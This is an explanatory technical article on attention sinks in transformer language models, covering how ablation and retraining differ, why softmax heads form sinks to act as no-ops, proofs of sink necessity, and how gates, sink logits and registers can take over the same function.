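# How to tell whether removing a neural network structure removes its function or moves it

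## Why good performance after removal does not show that a structure was unnecessary

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm gradually changes the weights until the network's outputs fit a body of data. Engineers choose the network's overall plan, or architecture, but nobody specifies what each part will do, so researchers have to work that out afterwards. A common method is to remove something (a layer, a module or a recurring pattern of activity) and measure how much worse the network performs.

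When researchers train a new network in which a structure is missing or cannot form, it often scores as well as the original, and they conclude that the task did not need the structure.

Because training adjusts all the weights together, a network that lacks one structure can learn to perform the same function with another. The function may therefore have been necessary even though the structure was replaceable. A network that has moved the function can score as well as one that has dropped it, so a good score doesn't show which happened.

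The best-studied case is the attention sink, a pattern in transformers, the architecture behind most large language models.

### Inside a transformer

A language model reads text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The model turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers that may be thousands long, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector and adds it to the token's vector. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) explains that the final total is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers added. Because the total is a sum, we can ask what one part of the model contributed to it, and a part can leave a token's vector unchanged by adding a vector of zeros.

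Each layer has a feed-forward block, which works on every token separately, and an attention block, which moves information between tokens. The attention block runs several *heads* side by side. From each token's vector a head computes a *query*, a *key* and a *value*, using three learned matrices. To update token $i$, the head multiplies the query of $i$ with the key of each token $j$ up to and including $i$, which gives a matching score $s_{ij}$. A function called *softmax* turns the scores into weights, and the head's output is the weighted average of the values:

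$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Because of the division, the weights on all the available tokens add up to one, so a head cannot give every token zero weight. Suppose a head compares a query with three keys and all three match poorly, with a score of −10 each. Each key still gets a weight of one third, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

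Most current models also place a *normalization layer* before each block. The usual kind, RMSNorm, rescales a vector to a fixed length, so the block receives the direction of the running total but not its size. A few unusual tokens have vectors that contain *massive activations*, values hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. After rescaling, these values dominate the vector and nearly all the others shrink towards zero.

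The usual score for a language model is its *loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over a test text. *Perplexity* is $e$ raised to the loss, so lower is better for both. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

### An attention sink, and a puzzle

In many attention heads of a trained language model, almost every token gives a large share of its attention to the first token in the text, whatever that token is. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2024) named this pattern the "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of its attention on average. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, 99% of heads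 met this threshold. When the input was random tokens, 91% still did.

The usual account blames the sum-to-one constraint, which forces a head with nothing to add to put its attention somewhere harmless.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, trained models with a *gate* on each head, a learned multiplier between 0 and 1 that scales the head's output. The first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and perplexity improved slightly, from 6.03 to 5.76. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, also trained gated models, which lost almost all of their attention sinks and had a perplexity of 10.0, against 10.1 without gates. Sinks appear in most heads of some widely used models, yet they can apparently be removed without worsening perplexity.

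Sun and colleagues report that sinks and massive activations can each be suppressed "without measurable degradation", and infer that the overlap between the two is not functionally necessary. They see a sink as a makeshift gate, which a model drops once it has a real one. Perplexity alone does not favour this explanation over the possibility that sinks never did anything.

### Structures, functions and carriers

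The confusion comes from using the word "sink" for both a structure and its function. A *structure* is a visible part or pattern in a network, such as a layer, a module or the bright column in the attention grid. Its *function* is what it does for the rest of the network, stated without naming the structure itself. "Letting a head add nothing to a token" is a function, but "drawing attention to the first token" only describes the structure again.

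A function's *carrier* is the part of a network that performs it, and different networks can have different carriers for the same function. In Llama, the carrier seems to be the first token. Each head in OpenAI's gpt-oss has a learnable *sink logit*, an extra number in the softmax denominator, and *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) treats this logit as serving the same purpose. *Relocation* means that a function continues after its former carrier is gone.

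Some definitions in the literature mix structure with function. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, includes carrying little information in its definition of a sink token. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) defines a sink only as a position that attracts disproportionate attention across many queries, and leaves its function open. The second definition is safer because it does not rule out informative sinks in advance. Using it, Fesser and colleagues found that some sinks in image-processing transformers carry a substantial value and add it to many tokens at once.

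### Ablation and retraining

Researchers remove structures in two ways. *Ablation* disables part of a trained network, with no further training. *Retraining without the part* means training a network, usually from scratch, in which the part is absent or cannot form. Papers often call both "ablation" (Sun and colleagues use the word for their from-scratch training runs), which is unfortunate because the two methods can give opposite results.

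Attention sinks are an example. A language model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, and keeping only the most recent ones saves memory. Xiao and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-13B with a book of 65,000 tokens. Perplexity was 5,158 when the cache held the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it held the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing the original first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the words themselves hardly mattered. MIT HAN Lab, which did the work, describes models that suddenly went from writing coherent text to producing nonsense. The damage varied a lot between models. Under the same treatment, perplexity rose from about 15 to 460 for MPT-7B, but only from 12 to 18 for Falcon-7B.

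The gated models show that sinks are not indispensable, so Llama's collapse after ablation shows only that this network, with its current weights, depends on its sink. All of Llama's other weights were trained with the sink present. If a head puts 90% of its attention on the first token and that token is removed, softmax spreads all the attention over the remaining tokens, and each remaining attention weight grows tenfold. The later layers then receive inputs unlike any they received in training.

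Retraining removes that problem, since all the weights can adjust to the structure's absence. A good score then shows that some network without the structure can do the task that well, but not how it does it. If the new architecture also contains a new part, as the gated models do, the result does not show that the old architecture could do without the structure. A model might need a sink only if it has no gates.

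*The Hydra Effect* (2023), and later Rushing and Nanda, found that when a researcher ablates an attention head or layer, later parts of the same network can change their output within a single forward pass (one run of the network on one input) and partly compensate. This self-repair can make the ablated part look less important than it was. Relocation differs from self-repair because the compensation develops during training and is part of the new network's ordinary operation.

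### Four explanations of an unchanged score

If a network retrained without some structure scores as well as the original, the simplest explanation is that what the structure did never mattered. The extreme size of massive activations is a plausible example. In the 7-billion-parameter models of Sun and colleagues, weight decay (a training setting that shrinks large weights) kept the largest activation at about 3,800, compared with more than 12,000 without it, and perplexity was no worse. This may be because once a few values dominate a token's vector, normalization produces almost the same result however much larger they grow. The comparison is not perfectly clean, since weight decay affects every weight in the model, but the extra size has no obvious function.

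Performance can also stay good because another part now performs the function. Gu and colleagues gave each head in a small language model an extra learned key whose value they fixed at zero. The sink moved from the first token to the new key, and the loss was nearly unchanged, at 3.72 against 3.73. The share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 18% to zero, while 73% of heads had a sink on the added key. Someone who measured only the first token would have wrongly concluded that sinks had disappeared and that the model could do without them. They might then remove the replacement too, and Gu and colleagues report that performance drops significantly when they remove added sink tokens or biases from a model trained with them.

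The change of architecture may also have removed the need for the structure. When Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others, attention sinks almost disappeared and the loss was 3.70. When they restored normalization, so that the weights again had to add up to one, sinks returned in 30% of heads. This is fairly convincing evidence that the constraint was responsible. At one billion parameters, the sigmoid model without normalization still had almost no sinks, though its loss was slightly higher than the softmax model's, at 3.10 against 3.07.

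Whether this result counts as removing the function or moving it depends on how one describes the function. If a sink's function is to absorb surplus attention, sigmoid attention removes the need for it because there is no surplus. If its function is to let a head add nothing, the head may need this as much as before, but can now do it by making all its attention weights small. The function has then moved into those weights. Much of the disagreement over whether a removed structure was "necessary" is about how to describe its function, and more measurements of the loss will not resolve it.

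Finally, the score may be too coarse to show what the network lost. Qiu and colleagues tested two models, one with gates and one without, on RULER, which measures how well a model uses long texts. The models scored 79.8 and 79.5 at a length of 32,000 tokens, but 58.8 and 31.7 after an extension to 128,000 tokens. The difference favoured the gated model, which has no sinks, but similar scores could hide a loss in the same way. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that the results for gates stop at 128,000 tokens.

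Perplexity is especially likely to hide the loss of a function, because it averages over every token in the test text. Rushing and Nanda found that heads tend to have sizeable direct effects on only a small fraction of tokens, so they measured self-repair on the top 2% for each head. If a function matters for one token in a thousand, and removing it raises the loss on that token by one unit, the average loss rises by 0.001 and a perplexity of 10.00 becomes 10.01. That change would be easy to miss, particularly if the substitute part brought some benefit of its own. Gates seem to bring such a benefit. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of their gain to the extra nonlinearity that a gate adds to the attention block, which is unrelated to sinks. Perplexity could therefore stay the same because a small improvement offsets the harm from losing the function.

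## What an attention sink does for a head that has nothing to add

An attention head runs on every token, including those for which it has nothing useful to compute. For these tokens, the best output is a vector at or near zero. Researchers call this a *no-op*, short for "no operation", and the usual explanation of attention sinks is that they make it possible.

### Why softmax makes a no-op hard

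A head's attention weights add up to one, so its output can be close to zero only if the values happen to cancel or if nearly all the weight falls on tokens whose values are close to zero.

Cancellation is hard to arrange because every text contains different tokens, and weights that cancel one set of values won't cancel the next. Attending to a single token with a tiny value is much simpler, as long as that token is always there. The first token is always there for later tokens to attend to. It has no earlier tokens to attend to itself, so nothing else in the text can alter its key or value. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's values are considerably smaller than those of other tokens.

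The head also has to score this token far above the others. Suppose 1,000 other tokens have equal scores. To receive 95% of the attention, the first token needs a score about 9.85 higher than theirs, because $e^{9.85}$ is roughly 19,000, or 19 times 1,000. If a relevant token then gets a still higher score, the weight moves to that token and the head adds something, so the same head can be idle for one token and active for the next.

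### How small the sink's value must be

Fesser and colleagues turned this reasoning into a bound. Suppose a token $s$ receives at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the attention from each of a group of tokens, and the head's output for each of them has a length of at most $\delta$. Let $V_{\max}$ be the length of the longest value vector. The sink contributes its weight times its value, which equals the whole output minus whatever the other tokens contribute. The whole output is no longer than $\delta$. The other tokens share at most $\varepsilon$ of the weight, so they contribute at most $\varepsilon V_{\max}$. Dividing by the sink's weight gives

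$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

If the sink takes 95% of the attention and the output is at most 5% as long as the longest value, the sink's value can be at most about 10.5% as long as the longest value. If the sink takes only 30%, the same formula gives a limit of 250%, which is uninformative because no value can exceed 100%. The bound is informative only when the sink takes more than half of the attention. A head can pass the 30% threshold of Gu and colleagues by giving the first token moderate weight everywhere, and in that case the bound doesn't show that the sink's value is short.

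Fesser and colleagues also trained a one-head network on sequences of 32 tokens. For some tokens the correct attention output was zero, and for the others the head had to cancel the token's own vector. For the zero-output tokens, the head put 99.29% of its attention on the first position, compared with 1.22% for the others. The value vector at that position had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for ordinary value vectors.

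Setting the sink's value to exactly zero left the network's error at 0.019. Replacing it with an ordinary value, without changing the attention weights, raised the error to 0.500. Blocking attention to the sink raised it to 0.144. So the heavy attention to the sink could carry information, and the head added almost nothing only because the sink's value was tiny. The researchers had made a sink easy to learn by supplying a first token with no task of its own, but they saw a similar pattern in large image models trained by others. In those models, zeroing the value of a no-op sink changed little, while blocking attention to it was much more disruptive.

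### Heads that switch between working and idling

The clearest example in a language model is a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that this head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the special token that opens every text. In the example plotted in the paper, the opening token had the smallest value vector and the apostrophe had the largest. The paper compares the head to an "if-else" statement whose default is to change the current token as little as possible.

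Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, found a head in Llama 2 7B (head 25 of layer 16) whose attention pattern depends on the kind of text. It spreads its attention over many tokens in GitHub code but concentrates on the first token in Wikipedia articles. When they set the head's output to zero, the model's loss rose considerably on code and hardly changed on Wikipedia. This is good evidence that the head was idle on prose, because it tests the effect of the head's output as well as where its attention went. The evidence covers only one head, which they chose because its behaviour was easy to interpret, though they report that many others also vary with context.

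Attention patterns alone don't reliably show how common such heads are. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, began by looking for heads with a high average weight on the first token. They concluded that model families other than Llama and GPT-2 needed different measures, such as the length of the head's output vector. This is expected if a head is a no-op whenever its output adds almost nothing, and an attention sink is only one way to produce such an output.

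Guo and colleagues also studied how the pattern forms by training a one-layer model on sequences of characters. The next character usually depends only on the current one, but after any of three trigger characters, it is a copy of the character before the trigger. The feed-forward block learned the ordinary transitions, and the attention head learned the copying. At non-trigger characters, the head attended to the first token, and removing the head did not worsen the model's predictions there.

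The model had nearly solved the task after 1,000 training steps, yet attention to the first token kept growing and that token's value kept shrinking. Guo and colleagues explain this as a feedback loop. A small value makes attending to the first token less harmful, so training raises the token's attention score. The extra attention makes any remaining value more harmful, so training shrinks the value further. They saw the same two trends in checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an open language model, but only on a single short prompt.

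Their mathematics did not settle whether the sink was necessary. In a simplified version of the model, the loss is just as low when the first token receives little attention, as long as its value exactly cancels the average value of the other tokens. This solution exists because the analysis holds the mix of preceding tokens fixed, but in real text that mix keeps changing.

### When a sink is provably necessary

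*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) introduces a task in which the content does change. Each sequence begins with a fixed start token and has one trigger token at a random later position. Every token carries an indicator of its type (start, trigger or ordinary), and every token except the start token also carries several random numbers as content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far, including the trigger but not the start token. At every other position it must output zero. Ran-Milo measures the error at the worst position of the worst possible sequence, so a model can't do well by being right most of the time.

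The first theorem concerns a single softmax layer with one head. If its error is small enough, it must put almost all its attention on the start token at every non-trigger position, in almost every sequence. "Almost all" can be as close to 100% as one likes, if the error is correspondingly small. The proof assumes that an accurate model has no such sink and derives a contradiction:

1. The first position can attend only to itself, and its correct output is zero. The start token's value must therefore be close to zero.
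2. Without a sink, some ordinary token regularly receives a noticeable share of the attention at a position where the output must be zero. The other values cannot be cancelling its contribution. Removing tokens from a softmax only increases the weights of those that remain, so the token would contribute at least as much in a very short sequence, where there is nothing to cancel it and the output must still be zero. Its value must be close to zero too.
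3. Since the content is random, this applies to a whole range of tokens. The range includes pairs that differ clearly in one content number and in nothing else.
4. Put each token of such a pair between the start token and a trigger. The two correct answers at the trigger are different, because each is the average of the trigger and a different token. But the head has erased both tokens, so all it can output is some multiple of the trigger's value. With at least two content numbers, one can choose a pair whose difference does not lie along that value, and then no multiples of it fit both answers.

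To ignore its input, a head has to attend elsewhere rather than erase the values, because it uses those values when a trigger appears. A further argument extends this result to positions after the trigger.

The second theorem covers models with several softmax layers and is weaker. In almost every sequence whose trigger comes at the third position or later, at least one layer must put almost all its attention on the start token at one or more non-trigger positions, but the theorem does not identify which layer. The reasoning is similar. If no layer has a sink, each layer keeps an attention share of at least $\varepsilon$ on the ordinary token at position two. After $D$ layers, a share of at least $\varepsilon^D$ remains, and the value map must again erase that token.

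For the third theorem, Ran-Milo replaces softmax with ReLU attention. Each token's weight is its score, or zero if the score is negative, divided by the number of tokens so far (excluding the start token), so the weights no longer have to add up to one. He constructs a one-layer model whose scores are all zero except at the trigger, where every token but the start token gets the same positive weight. This model solves the task exactly and never attends to the start token. The theorem shows that a sink-free solution exists, but not that every ReLU model will learn it. In his experiments with 16-token sequences, trained softmax models formed strong sinks and trained ReLU models formed none. Guo and colleagues had found the same contrast in their copying task.

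The sink is necessary because the total attention can't fall below a minimum. Ran-Milo notes that his argument also works for other attention rules, if the weights always add up to at least some positive amount and adding a token never increases another token's weight.

### What the theorems leave out

The theorems describe attention without feed-forward blocks or normalization. The multi-layer version also lacks residual connections, and each layer has a single head. The first theorem is false for a layer with two heads. For example, one head can average the ordinary tokens and the trigger at every position, while the other computes the same average with the opposite sign, except at the trigger, where it attends to the start token and outputs nothing. The two outputs cancel at every position but the trigger, so the layer performs a no-op there although neither head does. Neither head has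 a sink at any of the positions where the theorem requires one.

Training doesn't seem to favour this arrangement. In Ran-Milo's two-layer models with two heads per layer and residual connections, every head formed a sink. In a model with four layers and four heads per layer, at least one head formed no sink.

The proof of the second theorem also requires an error below roughly $10^{-32}$ to guarantee a sink of at least 90% in a 32-layer model. That is far smaller than the rounding errors of ordinary computer arithmetic. A better proof might allow a larger error, but the current result has little quantitative use for a model as deep as Llama.

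The task broadly resembles what real heads do, since the heads in Gemma and Llama also work under some conditions and idle under others. But the apostrophe head attends to one particular token instead of averaging everything before it. Ran-Milo says that his analysis carries over almost unchanged to retrieving a specific token, but he leaves the formal treatment to later work. A bigger difference is that language models are trained to minimize an average loss, which can stay low despite small unwanted updates or rare large ones. Their idle heads therefore don't have to output zero as exactly as the theorems require. The theorems make it very plausible that softmax heads that need a dependable no-op will form sinks, but they don't establish how many heads in a real model need one.

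Ran-Milo predicts that if engineers penalize attention to the first token but keep softmax, the model may recreate an equivalent sink at another position, head or layer. He recommends changing how a head represents "off", for example with a gate. He did not test the prediction, but it fits Gu and colleagues' finding that an added key replaced the first token as the sink.

### Sinks as a brake on mixing

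Barbero and colleagues accept that sinks produce approximate no-ops, and ask why a model would need so many. They argue that sinks limit *over-mixing*. Each attention layer replaces part of a token's vector with an average over other tokens. If this happens too often, or over too many tokens, the vectors become alike and the model loses the distinctions between them. A head that attends to a sink leaves the vectors almost unchanged, which slows the mixing.

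They express this as a limit on how much a small change to token $i$ at the input can affect token $j$ after $L$ layers:

$$\left\| \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar{a}^{(L)} \cdots \bar{a}^{(1)}$$

Each path leads from $i$ to $j$ through one token per layer. The factor $\bar{a}^{(\ell)}$ is the attention weight on the path's step at layer $\ell$, summed over the heads, with an extra term where the path stays on the same token. The constant $C$ limits how strongly any layer can amplify a change. Longer texts and deeper models have more paths. Attention to a sink leaves less for the steps between ordinary tokens, which makes the products smaller. The bound treats the attention weights as fixed, although they would change with the input.

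Unlike the no-op explanation, this account predicts that sinks should become more common as models grow and as their training texts get longer. In the Llama 3.1 models, the share of heads with more than 80% of their attention on the first token is 46% at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. Barbero and colleagues also trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, keeping the total amount of data the same. Sinks were almost absent at a length of 128 tokens and much more common at longer lengths, while the models' losses were similar.

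The comparison by size is weak evidence. A larger model has many more heads, and if they are more specialized, each will be idle more often, so the plain no-op account could predict the same trend. The comparison by length is harder for that account to explain, because softmax weights add up to one in a 128-token text just as in a longer one, and Ran-Milo's theorems apply to sequences as short as four tokens. Either these small models had few heads that needed a dependable no-op, or the heads achieved one without a sink. Over-mixing offers a reason, since an idle head does less damage when it has fewer tokens to mix in.

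Barbero and colleagues also changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, for instance "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers. As they had predicted, the change spread much further when they removed the opening token and with it the sink. As with any ablation, though, some of the extra spread may come from the unfamiliar input.

Their training runs show how large that problem can be. In a model trained on text that always began with a special opening token, 91% of heads had a sink by the 30% threshold, and the loss was 2.69. Removing the token at test time eliminated the sinks and raised the loss to 7.56. A model trained without a fixed opening token reached almost the same loss, 2.70, and 65% of its heads had a sink on whatever token came first. The first model needed the special token only because it had learned to put its sinks there.

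### Sinks as a constant in the scores

Gu and colleagues describe the first token's key as a *bias*, a constant that does not depend on the text's content. The key is short, which on its own would give low scores, but it points in nearly the same direction as other tokens' queries, so the scores are high. Similarly, Guo and colleagues found that when they appended 128 randomly chosen tokens to a prompt, all of them gave the first token nearly the same score in layer 24 of OLMo.

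The bias account explains how a sink can always be available and still let the head do its work. If the first token's score is constant, it acts as a threshold. Another token receives substantial attention only if its score comes close to the threshold or exceeds it. Otherwise, the head attends mostly to the sink. This fits easily with the no-op account. The bias account also predicts that the sink's score should hardly vary with the query, but it doesn't predict the size of the sink's value vector. A constant score combined with a large value vector would add the same vector to every token that attended to the sink, which is not a no-op. The small value vectors that Gu and colleagues measured suggest a no-op here.

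### Sinks that mark tokens

Many models also have sinks later in the text, often on punctuation, and their positions change with the prompt. Su and colleagues favour the no-op account overall in their survey, but they list these later sinks among the things the account has yet to explain. A head that only needs a harmless place to put its attention can already use the first token, so it should not need the later sinks.

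*Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) proposes that these later sinks label groups of tokens through a process called "catch, tag, release". A sink first catches the attention of the tokens that follow it. Its value then adds the same vector, the tag, to all of them. The tokens continue through the residual stream with this tag, which a later layer can use to pick them out as a group.

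In one example, a two-layer model reads a list of numbers containing a separator and must average the numbers after it. Each token has two coordinates, one for its number and one for a tag. In the first layer, every number after the separator attends almost entirely to the separator and receives a very large tag. In the second layer, the last token attends equally to the tagged numbers and ignores the rest, so its output is the required average.

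The first version of the paper later published at NeurIPS as *Attention Sinks* (2025) claimed to prove that averaging makes this mechanism necessary. The theorem only shows that a model with a specified set of weights computes the average, which leaves open whether a model without a sink could do so too. The NeurIPS abstract makes a weaker claim, that the mechanism can solve a small problem and emerges when a model is trained on it.

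The evidence from real models is suggestive. In Phi-3 Medium, a language model from Microsoft, Zhang and colleagues found a head in layer 3 with two sinks. The head's outputs fell into two clusters depending on which sink each token attended to, and similar clusters were still visible in layer 17. They also compared three methods of compressing the model by half. The model compressed with the method that preserved the sinks learned better from examples in the prompt than the other two, and its lead grew as the number of examples rose from zero to five. This fits the idea that tags help a model keep the examples apart, but the methods differ in other ways that could also affect how well a model learns from them.

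The conference version adds that researchers can read meaningful information from the tags, such as whether a statement is true. This is hard to reconcile with a sink whose only function is to contribute nothing, although it does not establish that the model uses the information.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the no-op and bias accounts are right about the first token and that tagging describes the later sinks. A no-op needs a value vector close to zero, while a tag needs one large enough for later layers to detect. The first thing to measure when deciding between them is therefore the length of the sink's value vector, which an attention map does not show. The answer also affects what could replace the sink, because a gate that scales a head's output to zero can serve as a no-op but cannot supply a tag.

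## How gates, sink logits and registers can do the same job

Adding a zero-value sink to an attention head multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which a gate does explicitly. A few lines of algebra show that this correspondence is exact.

### The gate inside a sink

Take one head and one token. Let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the head's scores for the ordinary tokens, let $z$ be its score for the sink, and write $S = \sum_j e^{s_j}$. Softmax gives ordinary token $j$ the weight

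$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{S + e^{z}} = \frac{S}{S + e^{z}} \cdot \frac{e^{s_j}}{S}$$

The last fraction is the weight $\tilde{a}_j$ that token $j$ would have if there were no sink. The fraction before it is the share of attention that all the ordinary tokens receive together, $1 - a_{\text{sink}}$. This share is the same for every $j$, so it comes out of the sum. The sink contributes nothing because its value is zero, which leaves

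$$o = (1 - a_{\text{sink}}) \sum_j \tilde{a}_j v_j$$

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, derive this identity and call the factor in front an implicit gate. Dividing its numerator and denominator by $S$ gives another form:

$$1 - a_{\text{sink}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,z - \ln S}} = \sigma(\text{LSE} - z)$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid function, and LSE (log-sum-exp) is $\ln S$. The LSE exceeds the highest ordinary score by between 0 and $\ln n$. The gate equals 1/2 when the LSE equals the sink's score.

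Suppose the sink scores 5, and two ordinary tokens score 1 and 0 in one case and 8 and 0 in another.

| | Scores 1 and 0 | Scores 8 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| LSE | 1.313 | 8.000 |
| Gate, σ(LSE − 5) | 0.0244 | 0.9526 |
| Weights without the sink | 0.7311 and 0.2689 | 0.9997 and 0.0003 |
| Gate times those weights | 0.0179 and 0.0066 | 0.9523 and 0.0003 |

Computing the softmax directly gives the same result. In the first case, the exponentials of 1, 0 and 5 are 2.718, 1 and 148.413. Dividing by their sum, 152.131, gives weights of 0.0179, 0.0066 and, for the sink, 0.9756. In the second case, the exponentials are 2,980.958, 1 and 148.413, and the weights are 0.9523, 0.0003 and 0.0474. The sink's score is 5 in both cases, but the head goes from almost closed to almost fully open because one token matches much better in the second.

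*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) contains a separate proof of the same equivalence. Fu and colleagues also use the equivalence in their software. Fast attention programs don't return individual attention weights, but they return the LSE, so one can run ordinary attention and then multiply the result by $\sigma(\text{LSE} - z)$.

### How well the identity fits a real first token

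When the sink is an actual token, its value is small but not zero, so it adds a term, $a_{\text{sink}} v_{\text{sink}}$, to the output. To see whether this term matters, Fu and colleagues set the first token's value to zero in two of Alibaba's trained Qwen models and tested them on nine benchmarks.

They describe the loss from doing this in every head as negligible. That is fair for Qwen3-14B, whose average score fell from 66.9 to 65.9, but Qwen3-8B's average fell from 70.4 to 64.1, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 75.4 to 50.3. When they changed only the heads in which the first token received over 75% of the attention on average, neither model's average score fell.

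The implicit gate therefore describes heads with strong sinks well. In some of the other heads of Qwen3-8B, the first token's value seems to carry something the model uses, although part of the damage may come from giving later layers unfamiliar inputs. Attention to the first token shouldn't always be treated as a gate closing.

### Adding one to the denominator

The simplest replacement for a sink is a change to softmax itself. Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, called softmax's inability to output nothing a bug, and proposed putting a one in the denominator:

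$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{1 + \sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The scores are the same as before, but the weights now add up to less than one. Three tokens that all score −10 get weights of about 0.00005 each instead of a third, so the head outputs almost nothing. The ratio between any two weights stays the same, so the tokens keep their ranking.

Since $e^0 = 1$, the added 1 has the same effect as an extra key with a score of zero and a value of zero. The implicit gate is $\sigma(\text{LSE})$. Miller pointed out that starting every text with a token whose vector is all zeros would have the same effect without changing softmax, as long as nothing in the network adds a constant to that vector. The token's key and value would both be zero, and a zero key gives a score of zero with any query.

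Miller wanted to remove the extreme values that make models hard to compress. He offered his idea as an opinion and asked others to test it.

A drawback is that every head has the same threshold. With two tokens at ordinary scores of 1 and 0, the gate is 79% open. In a text with 1,000 equally scored tokens, a head has to lower every score to about −9.85 to bring the gate to 5%. A first-token sink has to outscore the other tokens by the same amount to take 95% of the attention. Miller's version only changes the reference point from the first token's score to a fixed 0.

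### A learned sink logit

A sink logit replaces the one with $e^{b}$, where $b$ is a number that each head learns during training:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b} + \sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The implicit gate is now $\sigma(\text{LSE} - b)$, and Miller's softmax is the special case $b = 0$. A head with $b = 9.85$ is only 5% open when 1,000 tokens all score zero. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes this design as a learned bias in the denominator that lets a head attend to no tokens. The larger model has 36 layers with 64 heads each, so these biases make up only 2,304 of its about 117 billion parameters.

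A first-token sink's score can vary with the current token because it is the product of a query and a key, whereas the sink logit $b$ is constant. The identity doesn't show this difference, which may be small in practice, since Gu and colleagues and Guo and colleagues found that the first token's score behaves much like a constant.

However, keeping it constant may have a drawback. Fu and colleagues plotted queries and keys from several models and found that, in models with first-token sinks, the queries cluster around the first token's key and the other keys lie far from it. They argue that this limits how well the model can tell the other tokens apart, and that a sink logit removes the restriction. The plots show a difference, but they reduce high-dimensional vectors to two dimensions and compare models that also differ in other ways.

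Ran-Milo's proof needs two conditions. The first is a minimum total weight on the real tokens, and both changes to the denominator break it. With either change, that total is the implicit gate, and a head can make it arbitrarily small by lowering its scores. The second condition still holds, because an additional token only enlarges the denominator and so never increases another token's weight.

A single head with a sink logit can also solve this task. At every position except the trigger, the head gives all tokens a very low score. At the trigger, it gives equally high scores to every token except the start token. As these scores become more extreme, the error approaches zero, and no real token receives noticeable attention at the positions where the output must be zero. But if we count the sink logit as a token, the weights add up to one again, and the sink receives almost all the attention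 at those positions.

### A gate on the head's output

An output gate leaves softmax alone and multiplies the result. Qiu and colleagues compute it from the vector $x_i$ of the current token, taken after the normalization layer, and a learned matrix $W$:

$$o'_i = \sigma(x_i W) \odot o_i$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. In the simpler, *headwise* version, each head gets one multiplier. In the *elementwise* version, each channel of the head's output gets its own multiplier, so the gate can pass some channels and block others, which no zero-value sink can do. Miller had dismissed a similar gate, proposed by researchers at Qualcomm, because it added millions of parameters. In a 15-billion-parameter model, Qiu and colleagues needed 1.6 million parameters for headwise gates, about 0.01% of the model, and 201 million for elementwise ones.

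*Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such a gate acts after the attention weights are computed and does not change their normalization, so the weights still meet both of Ran-Milo's conditions. His theorem no longer applies, however, because it assumes that the output is a weighted average of the inputs passed through fixed matrices, and a gated head also has a multiplier that changes from token to token. Folding the multiplier into the weights removes their minimum total. In Ran-Milo's task, a gate could stay closed for every token except the trigger, and the head could then spread its attention evenly at the other positions without harm. He says that his claim does not cover gated attention.

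Some similar-looking gates can't do this job as directly. Qiu and colleagues also tried one that ignores the input and multiplies the output by the same learned numbers for every token, so it can't switch a head off for one token and on for the next.

A *value gate* multiplies each value $v_j$ by a number $g_j$ computed from that value. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* shows that the output is then

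$$\sum_j a_j g_j v_j = Z \sum_j \frac{a_j g_j}{Z}\, v_j, \qquad Z = \sum_j a_j g_j$$

This is a multiplier $Z$ times a weighted average, but the current token can influence $Z$ only through where it attends. To make $Z$ small, the head must attend to tokens whose gates are closed. It therefore still needs such tokens when it should add nothing to the output, which explains why the same paper finds that a value gate leaves the attention sink in place.

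### A register

A register is an extra learned token in the input that stands for no word. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* tests a version called a sink token, which comes at the start of every text and has a learned key and a learned value. Writing $a_r$ for the attention it receives and $v_r$ for its value, the output is

$$o = (1 - a_r) \sum_j \tilde{a}_j v_j + a_r v_r$$

The first term is the gated average. The second adds the register's value, with more weight as the gate closes. If $v_r$ is zero, the register is equivalent to a first-token sink with a zero value. Gu and colleagues fixed the values of the extra keys they added to each head at zero, whereas an ordinary register's value has to become zero through training.

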